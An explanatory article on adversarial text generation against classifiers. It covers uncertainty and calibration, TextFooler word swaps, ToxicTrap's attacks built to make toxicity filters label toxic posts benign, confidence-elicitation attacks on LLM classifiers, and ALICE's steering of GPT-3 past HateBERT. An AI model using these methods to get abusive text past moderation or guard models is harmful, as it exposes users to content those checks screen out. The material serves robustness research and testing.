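# Using a classifier's uncertainty to guide adversarial text generation, and what it shows about robustness

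## What a classifier's score says, and what it means to fool it

Uncertainty-guided adversarial text generation produces texts that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly. A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into classes, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Online platforms use classifiers to check users' posts, and chatbot companies use classifiers called guard models to check what users type and what the chatbot answers. A classifier also computes a score, which is the probability it assigns to a class. An edit can change the score without changing the label, so a program that writes or rewrites texts can use the score to measure how close it is to causing an error and keep the changes that bring it closer. Researchers use these methods to attack classifiers, test them and make new training data for them. Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when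 someone words a text to defeat it. What the results show about robustness depends on what the score measures and what counts as an error.

### From text to label

A neural classifier first turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google, add a special marker to the text and take the network's internal state at that marker as the vector for the whole text, as Ru, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space*, describe. A final layer then computes one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a class c with logit z_c:

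p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose someone posts "you absolute walnut" and the classifier computes a logit of 2 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of "toxic" is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 10 would give the same probability.

The system converts a probability into a label by applying a threshold. The walnut comment counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The decision boundary is the set of texts at which the label switches.

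Two simple quantities express how undecided the classifier is about a text. The margin is the probability of the most likely class minus that of the runner-up, here 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Entropy takes in all the classes:

H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. The maximum for two classes is 1 bit. The walnut comment has an entropy of about 0.53 bits.

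| Gap between logits | Probability of likelier class | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

With two classes, margin and entropy always rank texts in the same order, but with three the rankings can differ. For example, a text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a margin of zero and an entropy of 1 bit, while a text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a margin of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The first text is more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy. A generator that aims for maximum uncertainty will therefore produce different texts depending on which measure it uses.

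Entropy is highest when the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and this point lies on the decision boundary only if the threshold is 0.5. If a platform removes posts scoring above 0.8, the entropy at its boundary is 0.72 bits, and the platform treats a post scoring 0.5 as harmless even though the classifier is most uncertain there. High uncertainty and closeness to the decision boundary are therefore different targets, except at a threshold of 0.5, which much of the literature uses.

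### Ambiguous texts and unfamiliar ones

A score near 0.5 can have two different causes. One is that the text is ambiguous. "You absolute walnut" may be a joke between friends or an insult to a stranger, so people who read it without context will disagree, and more examples of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The other is that the classifier's training data lacked something in the text, such as slang that anyone who uses it would understand. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more training data can reduce it.

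The line between the two is not firm. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split "a modeling convention" because the same variability can fall on either side, depending on the model and the information it receives. If the classifier could see the whole conversation, the walnut comment might no longer be ambiguous.

A single score does not separate the two causes. Several classifiers, trained separately on the same task, can go some way towards it. Take one pair of models that both give the walnut comment a 0.5, and another pair in which one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and so the entropy of the average is 1 bit in both. Yet the first two models agree that the text could go either way, while in the second pair each model is fairly sure and they contradict each other. The standard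 measure of this disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. For M models it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the models' own entropies:

MI = H(average of p₁, …, p_M) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

For the first pair this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second, each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this quantity to decide which examples a person should label next, and named the method BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. They wanted examples on which each model is confident but the models disagree. They pointed out that selecting by entropy alone can repeatedly pick texts close to the boundary or texts with noisy labels. A generator that maximises a single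 classifier's entropy may likewise produce sentences that are merely ambiguous, which reveal little about the classifier's mistakes.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both mutual information as a measure and the idea that total uncertainty is a sum of two parts. One difficulty, which Gillis and Trappenberg also describe, is that mutual information stays low when models differ but each is uncertain. Two models that give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 assign opposite labels at a threshold of 0.5, yet their mutual information is only 0.03 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead uses the variance of the probabilities across models, which avoids several formal defects of mutual information. This changes little for the same pair, since the disagreement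 accounts for 0.01 of a total variance of 0.25. The low figure is defensible because 0.6 and 0.4 are close as probabilities, but a low value does not guarantee that the models would assign the same label.

### Whether 0.9 means nine times out of ten

The softmax function produces positive numbers that add up to 1, but its formula doesn't guarantee that they are true probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which has to be tested on data. By the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, gets 80 of them right. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, so a toxicity score of 0.1 is a confidence of 0.9 in "not toxic".

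The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of correct predictions (acc) and the average confidence (conf), and weights the gaps by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.95, but it gets only 48 (80%) right. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.65, and it gets 26 (65%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

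Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were overconfident, and offered a plausible explanation. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing the probabilities of the right answers closer to 1, so its confidence keeps rising after its accuracy has stopped improving. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged.

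Guard models built on language models show the same tendency. Such a model answers in words, so an evaluator computes its confidence by applying the softmax to only the logits of "safe" and "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine openly available guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for screening users' prompts and 11.4% for screening chatbots' answers, and several models made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

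A classifier with a low ECE can still be fooled, because ECE is an average over a collection of texts. Even a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary posts gets five of every hundred predictions wrong when its confidence is 0.95. An attacker can look for those five or write more texts like them. Prompts written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards are one test of this. On a set of these prompts, WildGuard, the best calibrated of the nine guard models on ordinary prompts, had an ECE of 34.9%, even though its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was a high 92.8%.

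### What counts as fooling the classifier

An adversarial text is one that the classifier labels wrongly although a human reader would label it as its author intended. Most research starts from an existing text that the classifier gets right and alters it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state two formal conditions for an original X, an altered version X_adv and a classifier F:

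F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

The classifier's label must change, and the similarity between the two texts must stay above a minimum ε. The definition also requires that people give both texts the same label. This requirement is central, but the formula replaces it with an automatic similarity measure.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that meets the requirement. A classifier of film reviews correctly rated as negative a sentence advising readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" turned the prediction positive, though no reader would take the new sentence as positive. In another example from the paper, the attack program replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike" in a favourable review. The prediction turned negative, but the review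 had arguably become negative too, so counting every flipped label as a success would miss the difference between the two cases.

This problem is smaller for images, because an attacker can alter pixels so slightly that the two pictures look identical to any viewer, and the true label clearly hasn't changed. Morris and colleagues point out that two different strings of words are never indistinguishable. Readers can see even a one-word change, and it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore rely on approximate measures of similarity in meaning, typically using a second neural network to turn each sentence into a vector and comparing the vectors. They must then choose how similar two sentences have to be to count as equivalent.

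That choice greatly affects the results. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits made by two well-known attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, averaged 3.28, and an earlier attack averaged 2.70. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

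In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews, including some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the intended label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for roughly 17 points of the drop from full agreement. Agreement varied by attack. It was 55.4% for two of them, which is close to chance, and 85.9% for TextFooler, which is not significantly below the originals. TextFooler scored poorly on preserving meaning, but a clumsy rewrite of a bad review can lose much of its sense and still read as a bad review.

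Whether an altered text must keep its meaning or only its correct label depends on the use. In a test of a toxicity classifier, the label matters, because the classifier makes no mistake when it passes a text that no longer reads as an insult. Keeping the meaning is a stricter condition, but it doesn't always preserve the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

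A text that a generator writes from scratch has no original to compare it with. Its intended label comes from the generator's instructions, such as to write a friendly message, and only a reader can confirm that the text fits that label. If readers split evenly, as they might over the walnut, the text has no settled true label, and 0.5 is a reasonable score for the classifier to give it.

### Gradients, scores or labels alone

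How much an attacker learns about the classifier's uncertainty depends on their access. An attacker who has the model's files can compute gradients, which give the rate at which the score would change for a small change in each number of the text's vector. The gradient shows the direction towards the decision boundary without trial and error. But text comes in whole words, so the point it leads to may not correspond to any sentence. Ru and colleagues, who used such attacks to find useful training examples, therefore looked up the real sentences whose vectors were closest. Full access also gives the attacker the exact logits and lets them run the model repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). These runs stand in for several separate models, with less computation, and give a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty, though according to Gillis and Trappenberg they tend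 to understate it on unfamiliar inputs.

An attacker who can only submit texts and read scores can still get every text's entropy and margin if the service returns a probability for each class. The attacker has to find which edits help by trying them and comparing scores, which takes queries. Against a BERT classifier, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, or even be a probability. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their comparison because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities, but a search only needs a number that falls as the text gets closer to fooling the classifier. However, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that gradient-based and score-based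 searches both stall when a classifier's confidence hardly varies from text to text.

To an attacker who sees only labels, a post that scores 0.51 looks the same as one that scores 0.99. The attacker can still estimate how close a text is to the boundary by making many small edits and counting how many flip the label, but this takes far more queries and gives a much coarser estimate. Published descriptions tend not to distinguish this case clearly from one where the attacker also sees scores. Jin and colleagues, for example, use "black-box" for an attacker who cannot see inside the model but does receive its confidence scores, so a high success rate for a black-box attack may not carry over to a service that returns only a label.

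## Changing words in a text by following the classifier's score

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can start from a text that the classifier labels correctly and swap its words one at a time, keeping the swaps that lower the score of the correct class. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, does this by first finding the words that most affect the score and then looking for substitutes for them. Many later attacks changed parts of this method but kept the two steps in the same order.

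### Ranking the words and replacing them

To measure how much a word matters, the program deletes it and submits the rest of the text to the classifier. For a text X with the correct label Y, the importance of a word w is the fall in the score F_Y:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word is enough to change the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. With two classes, the scores add up to 1, so this rise equals the fall in the original label's score and the word's importance doubles. The program then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would ruin the grammar.

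Take the restaurant review "The soup was bland and the service slow", and suppose a classifier scores it 0.94 for "negative". (All the scores in this example are invented.) Deleting the words that aren't stop words gives these results:

| Deleted word | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| bland | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| slow | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| soup | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| service | 0.93 | 0.01 |

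The program starts with "bland" and collects up to 50 words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). TextFooler uses word vectors designed to put synonyms close together and opposites far apart. Say the list contains "tasteless", "insipid", "blandness" and "beige". The program drops "blandness" because it is a noun, and "beige" because the resulting sentence is too unlike the original, as measured by a second network. It submits the two remaining versions to the classifier, which gives a score of 0.91 for "tasteless" and 0.70 for "insipid". Neither score is below the 0.5 threshold for changing the label, so the program keeps "insipid", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "slow".

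For "slow", suppose "sluggish" gives 0.58, "gradual" 0.46 and "unhurried" 0.41. The last two change the label, so the program picks whichever of them keeps the sentence most similar to the original, even if it doesn't have the lowest score. If that is "unhurried", the search ends with "The soup was insipid and the service unhurried", which the classifier labels positive. The attack would have failed if the program had run out of words to replace before the label changed.

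Jin and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. On long reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed. When they chose the same share of words at random instead of by rank, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

### Why a fall in the score can replace a gradient

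A gradient gives the slope of the score, and anyone who can evaluate a function can estimate its slope without knowing its formula. For a function f of one number, the estimate compares two nearby values:

f′(x) ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

Deleting a word is a large step of this kind, and the fall in the score shows how steep the slope is in that direction. Trying a substitute is another such step. Each query gives the attacker one measurement, whereas a single gradient computation covers every word, but the query measures the effect on an actual text.

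TextFooler ranks the words only once, on the original text, so it misses any word that starts to matter only after another has changed. It also never undoes a swap. Like a gradient-based search, it stalls when the classifier's scores are so extreme that changing a word barely affects them.

An attacker seems to lose little by not having gradients, apart from sometimes needing more queries. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) compares ranking words by gradients with ranking them by deletion in attacks on toxicity classifiers. On a classifier that sorts comments into toxic and benign, attacks using gradients had a 98.7% success rate with 27 queries per text, and those using deletion had 99.2% with 48. On a classifier of tweets, deletion did slightly better (71.5% against 67.6%) with about the same number of queries.

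Attacking a text of n words takes one query for the original, n for the deletions, and one for each substitute that passes the filters. The soup review took 1 + 8 + 2 + 3 = 14 queries. TextFooler needed 166 queries for a film review of about 20 words, so most of them tested substitutes. For news articles of 885 words, it needed an average of 4,403.

The number of queries stays manageable because the program doesn't try every combination of substitutes. Ten words with 50 substitutes each can form about 10¹⁷ different texts, of which TextFooler tests at most 500. A genetic algorithm explores more of them by keeping a population of altered texts and recombining the best. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on short film reviews with the same filters. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts with 3,226 queries per text, compared with 91.1% and 77 queries for TextFooler's search. The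 extra four percentage points are hardly worth the additional queries for an attacker who pays for them or whose account a service might block.

### Substitutes that fit the sentence

TextFooler's word vectors don't reflect the sentence around a word, so its substitutes for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" might include "broke". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) keeps the ranking by deletion but takes substitutes from a masked language model, a version of BERT that fills in blanks. It blanks out a word and collects the model's 50 most likely fillers. It can also insert a new word next to an existing one.

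A word that fits the sentence can still reverse its meaning, as "bad" does when it replaces "good" in "the food was good". Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore removed replacements that were a different part of speech from the original word or made the sentence too dissimilar to the original. For reviews, they also removed opposites.

Better-fitting replacements did not by themselves make the attack stronger. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 30.7%, while BAE's replacements reduced it only to 44.1%. When BAE also inserted words, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that the replacements alone are weaker because the filler model and the classifier are both based on the same BERT, so the fillers barely change the classifier's internal state. Human judges found the texts with BAE's replacements more natural, rating them about 3.9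 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for TextFooler's texts.

### Whether the edited text keeps its label

In the soup review, "unhurried" can be a compliment. Most readers would probably still call the review negative because it still calls the soup insipid, but after one more swap like that, the classifier's "positive" label might be correct.

Several studies have asked people to check TextFooler's output. In Jin and colleagues' own study, people's labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of film reviews. Garg and Ramakrishnan's judges recognised the intended sentiment in 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts, depending on the dataset, and in 90% to 96% of the originals. The 85.9% that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured lies between the two studies' results for altered texts. So for sentiment, most of TextFooler's successes are real errors by the classifier, but a noticeable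 minority are not.

Agreement was lower, at 85%, when Jin and colleagues attacked classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. A program that swaps "kid" for "girl" in the second sentence has therefore changed the right answer, and a classifier that changes its label in response has made no mistake.

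The edits do worse at keeping the meaning. In a survey for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that the substitutes preserved the meaning. This held for every attack compared, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) traces the problem to how attacks find and filter substitutes. Attacks that use WordNet, a database of synonyms, ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, and a high similarity between vectors doesn't rule out a change of meaning. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the example of a film review in which TextFooler's filters let through a swap of "compelling" for "unconvincing". To prevent such changes, that paper rejected any swap that changed the part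 of speech or raised the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, by more than 25%. A user study confirmed that the remaining edits kept the label.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for robustness. Morris and colleagues applied stricter filters to TextFooler's word swaps on short film reviews, which cut its success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%. They concluded that classifiers are fairly robust to swaps that really preserve meaning and grammar. Most of the drop came from the limit on how far a substitute may be from the original word. Removing that limit raised the rate to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

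But the strict filters also reject clumsy edits that keep the correct label. If about four in five of TextFooler's successes keep their label, as the lower figures from human evaluations suggest, the classifier makes real errors on roughly 70% of these reviews. This estimate is rough because it combines different studies, but it is far closer to the original figure than to 10.6%.

### ToxicTrap

Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter gains only when the filter labels toxic text as non-toxic. Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services designed ToxicTrap, a family of attacks, to cause this error, starting from texts the classifier correctly labels toxic. Its main novelty is the goal function, the rule for determining whether the search has succeeded and how close it is to success.

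The multiclass tweet classifier in the experiments gave each text exactly one of three labels: benign, offensive or hateful. An attack that accepted any wrong label could stop once the label changed from "hateful" to "offensive", but a platform that removes both kinds of post would still remove it. ToxicTrap therefore counts an attack as successful only when the label becomes "benign".

A multilabel classifier can attach several labels to one text and computes a separate probability for each, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. An edit might lower "insult" and leave "threat" where it was. ToxicTrap requires "benign" to score above 0.5 and every toxic label to score below 0.5. To get there, the search maximises a sum over all the labels, where t stands for each toxic label in turn:

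G = p(benign) + Σ_t (1 − p(t))

With five toxic labels, G can be at most 6. Suppose a comment scores 0.10 for "benign", 0.90 for "insult", 0.30 for "obscene" and 0.05 for each of the other three, which makes G = 3.75. An edit that moves the first three scores to 0.45, 0.55 and 0.20 raises G to 4.55. No label has changed, but the search keeps the edit because all three scores moved in the intended direction.

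Bespalov and colleagues attacked three toxicity classifiers, two for comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and one for tweets, all based on BERT or a smaller version of it. Their program replaced words with near neighbours and altered some spellings. It ranked the words by swapping each for a placeholder instead of deleting it. The researchers then generated adversarial texts from the training data, kept the original toxic labels, trained each classifier on the enlarged set and attacked it again. F1 here measures performance on ordinary texts, with a maximum of 1.

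| Classifier | Attack success, before → after retraining | Queries per text | F1 on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxic or benign | 99.3% → 60.3% | 48 → 104 | 0.823 → 0.823 |
| Comments, multilabel | 98.8% → 71.7% | 49 → 91 | 0.587 → 0.594 |
| Tweets, three classes | 72.2% → 11.2% | 48 → 75 | 0.730 → 0.738 |

The altered spellings added little. With near neighbours alone, the attack still succeeded on 95.9% of texts in the multilabel case.

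Retraining made every classifier harder to fool without hurting performance on ordinary texts, but the gains varied greatly. The multilabel classifier could still be fooled on seven texts in ten. The tweet result is the most impressive, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the second attack on that classifier ranked words by replacing them with a placeholder or by deleting them. The two methods had worked about equally well before retraining, so the inconsistency probably matters little.

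Bespalov and colleagues also retrained the tweet classifier on texts from five older attacks, including TextFooler, which they had adapted to aim for "benign". ToxicTrap's success rate then fell to 6.1%, although none of its own texts were in the training data. One of the five attacks combines the same kinds of spelling change with the same word vectors as ToxicTrap and differs mainly in considering 5 neighbours per word instead of 20, so it is generous to present this result as robustness to an unseen attack, as they do. This version of retraining also lowered F1 on ordinary tweets from 0.730 to 0.685.

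The bigger doubt is whether the altered texts are still toxic, because the success rates count texts that passed automatic filters, whether or not a reader would still find them toxic. In one example, the program replaced an expletive about a band's "arena tour" with "lousy". The classifier scored the new text 0.906 for "benign", and most readers would probably agree. Bespalov and colleagues noticed that some texts were no longer toxic when a masked language model supplied the substitutes. Some of the 98.8% are therefore not classifier errors, and the published figures don't show how many.

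Retraining raises the same doubt, because a classifier that learns from such texts to treat "lousy" as offensive will resist the attack better only by flagging harmless posts. The steady F1 scores suggest that retraining did little damage on ordinary texts, but they don't measure how the retrained classifiers treat mild wording that rarely appears in the test data.

### Classifiers built on large language models

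A large language model can act as a classifier when a user describes the task in a prompt. Many commercial services return only the model's answer, so TextFooler has no score to follow. An attacker can, however, prompt the model for a confidence rating. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) used this rating in place of the score to attack two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

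Their program asks the model for several guesses at the label, 20 in most of the tests, and then for its confidence in each, on a scale of five words from "lowest" to "highest". It converts those words into points from 1 to 5, adds up the points for each class and uses each class's share of the total as its score. The rest of the method is a simpler version of TextFooler. The program chooses up to five words at random, tries synonyms from the same word vectors and keeps any swap that lowers the score of the correct class.

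The attack succeeded on 18% to 20% of film reviews, 31% to 38% of news items and 39% to 46% of yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning. The better of two earlier attacks that use only labels succeeded on 10% to 16%, about 26% to 27%, and 30% to 31%, respectively. An attack without feedback succeeded less than 4% of the time. The stated confidence is therefore useful for guiding an attack, though it is a cruder signal than a probability. Successful attacks took 11 to 43 queries on average. One of the label-only attacks needed several times as many but finished each test sooner, presumably because the model takes longer to answer a request for 20 guesses.

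The gap between the 20% for film reviews and TextFooler's 87% against BERT doesn't show that language models are four times as robust, because Formento and colleagues allowed at most five swaps, chose the words at random and had no real probabilities to follow. The high rate on the yes-or-no questions is also hard to interpret, because both models answered only about 60% of these correctly before the attack. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of the correct answers were probably easy to change.

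Changed meaning also remains a problem. One review praised a film as a "refreshingly serious look at young women". The program replaced "refreshingly" with "blithely", which raised the score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33, and then replaced "look" with "heed", which raised it to 0.78. The new sentence is ungrammatical and no longer contains the word of praise, so a reader might also be unsure how to label it. It counted as a success because the classifier's label changed and the two sentences scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity.

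TextFooler is still a standard test. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses it as one of three attacks for judging a new defence. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies it to classifiers with 110 to 250 million parameters, the largest about a thirtieth the size of Llama-3-8B. Researchers working on larger models have begun to drop synonym lists. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write adversarial texts, with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as the target classifiers, and reports that the texts also fooled models that had played no part in the attack. TextFooler's edits are more specific to their target. Two older kinds of classifier still correctly labelled about 85% of the long film reviews that fooled BERT. GPT-4o and the Llama-3 models date from 2024, so results against them may not hold for the models of 2026.

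## Steering a language model towards classifier errors while it writes

Attacks that swap synonyms need an existing text. A language model can instead write a new one, and the classifier's score can influence every word it chooses. The result tends to read better than a text with swapped words, but its true label is less certain.

### Beam search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely text. Suppose a model continues "The cake was" with "very" (probability 0.5) or "a" (0.4). The most likely token after "very" is "good", at 0.3, and the most likely token after "a" is "triumph", at 0.6. "A triumph" is therefore more likely than "very good" (0.24 against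 0.15), but a program that chooses "very" first can't find it.

Beam search avoids this by keeping several unfinished texts at once. At each step the program extends each text with possible next words, ranks the results and keeps the best few. The ranking normally uses the sum of the words' log-probabilities, which gives the same order as the product of their probabilities. It can also include other criteria, which researchers had already used to force particular words into a text or keep them out.

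### Adding the classifier's score

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, added the score of a toxicity classifier to the ranking. They named the method ALICE, for Adversarial Language Imitation with Constrained Exemplars. For a candidate word w and a class c that the attacker wants the classifier to choose, the program computes:

score(w) = λ_L · log p_LM(w | text so far) + λ_C · log p_CLF(c | text so far + w)

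The first probability comes from the language model and the second from the classifier. The weights λ_L and λ_C set how much each counts.

Take a language model that is writing mild insults and has got as far as "Your cooking is". The attacker wants the classifier to choose "benign". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, two candidate words compare as follows:

| Next word | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of "benign" | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
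|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.41 | −1.29 |
| memorable | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.20 | −1.86 |

The language model favours "awful" by a factor of 3, while the classifier's probability favours "memorable" by a factor of 4.5. The word with the higher score wins, so equal weights favour "memorable", which has the larger factor, and a heavier weight on the language model favours "awful".

Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios matter. Raising the probability of "benign" from 0.01 to 0.02 earns as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90, and going from 0.90 to 0.99 earns very little. The steering is therefore strong while the classifier is still confident in the right label, and once the classifier is fooled, the language model chooses almost alone. (A program that maximised entropy would aim for 0.5 instead.)

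ALICE needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 as the generator and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, as the target classifier. They gave both terms equal weight and kept ten unfinished texts at a time. OpenAI's service limited them to the 100 most likely next tokens for each text, so there were up to 1,000 candidates per step. Sentences could be up to 30 tokens long, so the classifier may have to score up to 30,000 texts for one sentence, far more than TextFooler needs. This is feasible when the classifier runs on the attacker's own computer, but much less so when it is a service that charges for queries or limits them.

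### Missed cases and false alarms

Each prompt consists of five example sentences, and GPT-3 adds another in the same style. To find toxic texts that the classifier misses, the program uses toxic examples and steers GPT-3 towards the classifier's "benign" label. It uses benign examples and steers towards "toxic" to find false alarms. In one false alarm, a classifier flagged a sentence that only said racism, sexism and child abuse were wrong.

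In both cases the prompt and the classifier term push the text in opposite directions, and either can have the stronger effect. "Your cooking is memorable" might continue "and so was the ambulance", which is still an insult, or "and I'd love the recipe", which isn't. The classifier would be correct to label the second version "benign", so the attack would have failed, and only human readers can detect that. Hartvigsen and colleagues present this effect as a further use of ALICE, since the same steering can make a language model's output less toxic.

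They tested this by using each of 125 prompts twice, once with ALICE and once with top-k sampling, which picks each word at random from the k likeliest. Of the texts from toxic prompts, annotators judged 67.7% of the sampled ones toxic but only 40.3% of ALICE's. On a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (very offensive), the average was 3.75 with sampling and 2.97 with ALICE. Using the prompt's label as the text's true label would therefore have counted many correct classifications as errors.

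A larger evaluation of 8,960 texts gave a different picture:

| Annotators' and HateBERT's labels | ALICE | Top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from toxic prompts that are toxic | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Texts from benign prompts that are benign | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Toxic texts that fool HateBERT | 59.0% | 26.9% |
| Benign texts that fool HateBERT | 15.5% | 11.4% |

Here ALICE's texts kept the intended toxicity more often than the sampled ones. The smaller test isolates the effect of steering better, because both methods used the same prompts, but it included only 62 toxic prompts. The larger test used random draws from the dataset, so the two methods' prompts may have differed in strength. In both tests, about a third or more of the texts from toxic prompts were not clearly toxic.

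The evidence that ALICE fools its target is more consistent. In the smaller test, 26.4% of ALICE's texts fooled HateBERT, compared with 16.8% of sampled texts. In the larger test, ALICE more than doubled the share of toxic texts that HateBERT missed. It had much less effect on false alarms, perhaps because benign examples rarely lead GPT-3 to offer the kind of words that HateBERT flags.

### What ToxiGen contains

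Hartvigsen and colleagues used these prompts to build ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with nearly equal numbers of toxic and benign prompts for each group. The balance addresses a known weakness of toxicity classifiers, which can learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. This can happen because posts that mention a minority are often hateful in data collected from online platforms. In one earlier dataset, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts.

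The second aim was implicit toxicity, meaning hostility expressed without slurs or swear words. A check against a list of such words classed 98.2% of the statements as implicit. The researchers collected benign examples from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They then had GPT-3 write more, picked the best and repeated this until they had 20 to 50 sentences for each prompt set.

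Only 14,174 of the statements, about 5%, come from ALICE. The rest come from top-k sampling without a classifier. A classifier's result on all of ToxiGen therefore shows how it handles implicit toxicity, but little about how it would handle texts steered against it.

Three annotators rated each of 792 statements in the test set. A majority judged 90.5% of the statements to be written by humans. All three annotators agreed on the toxicity of 55.2%, and at least two agreed on 93.4%. ALICE's texts were also more predictable to another language model, GPT-2, with an average perplexity of 24 compared with 105 for the sampled texts. This was expected because beam search favours likely words, but it means that the attack did not produce odd wording as TextFooler does.

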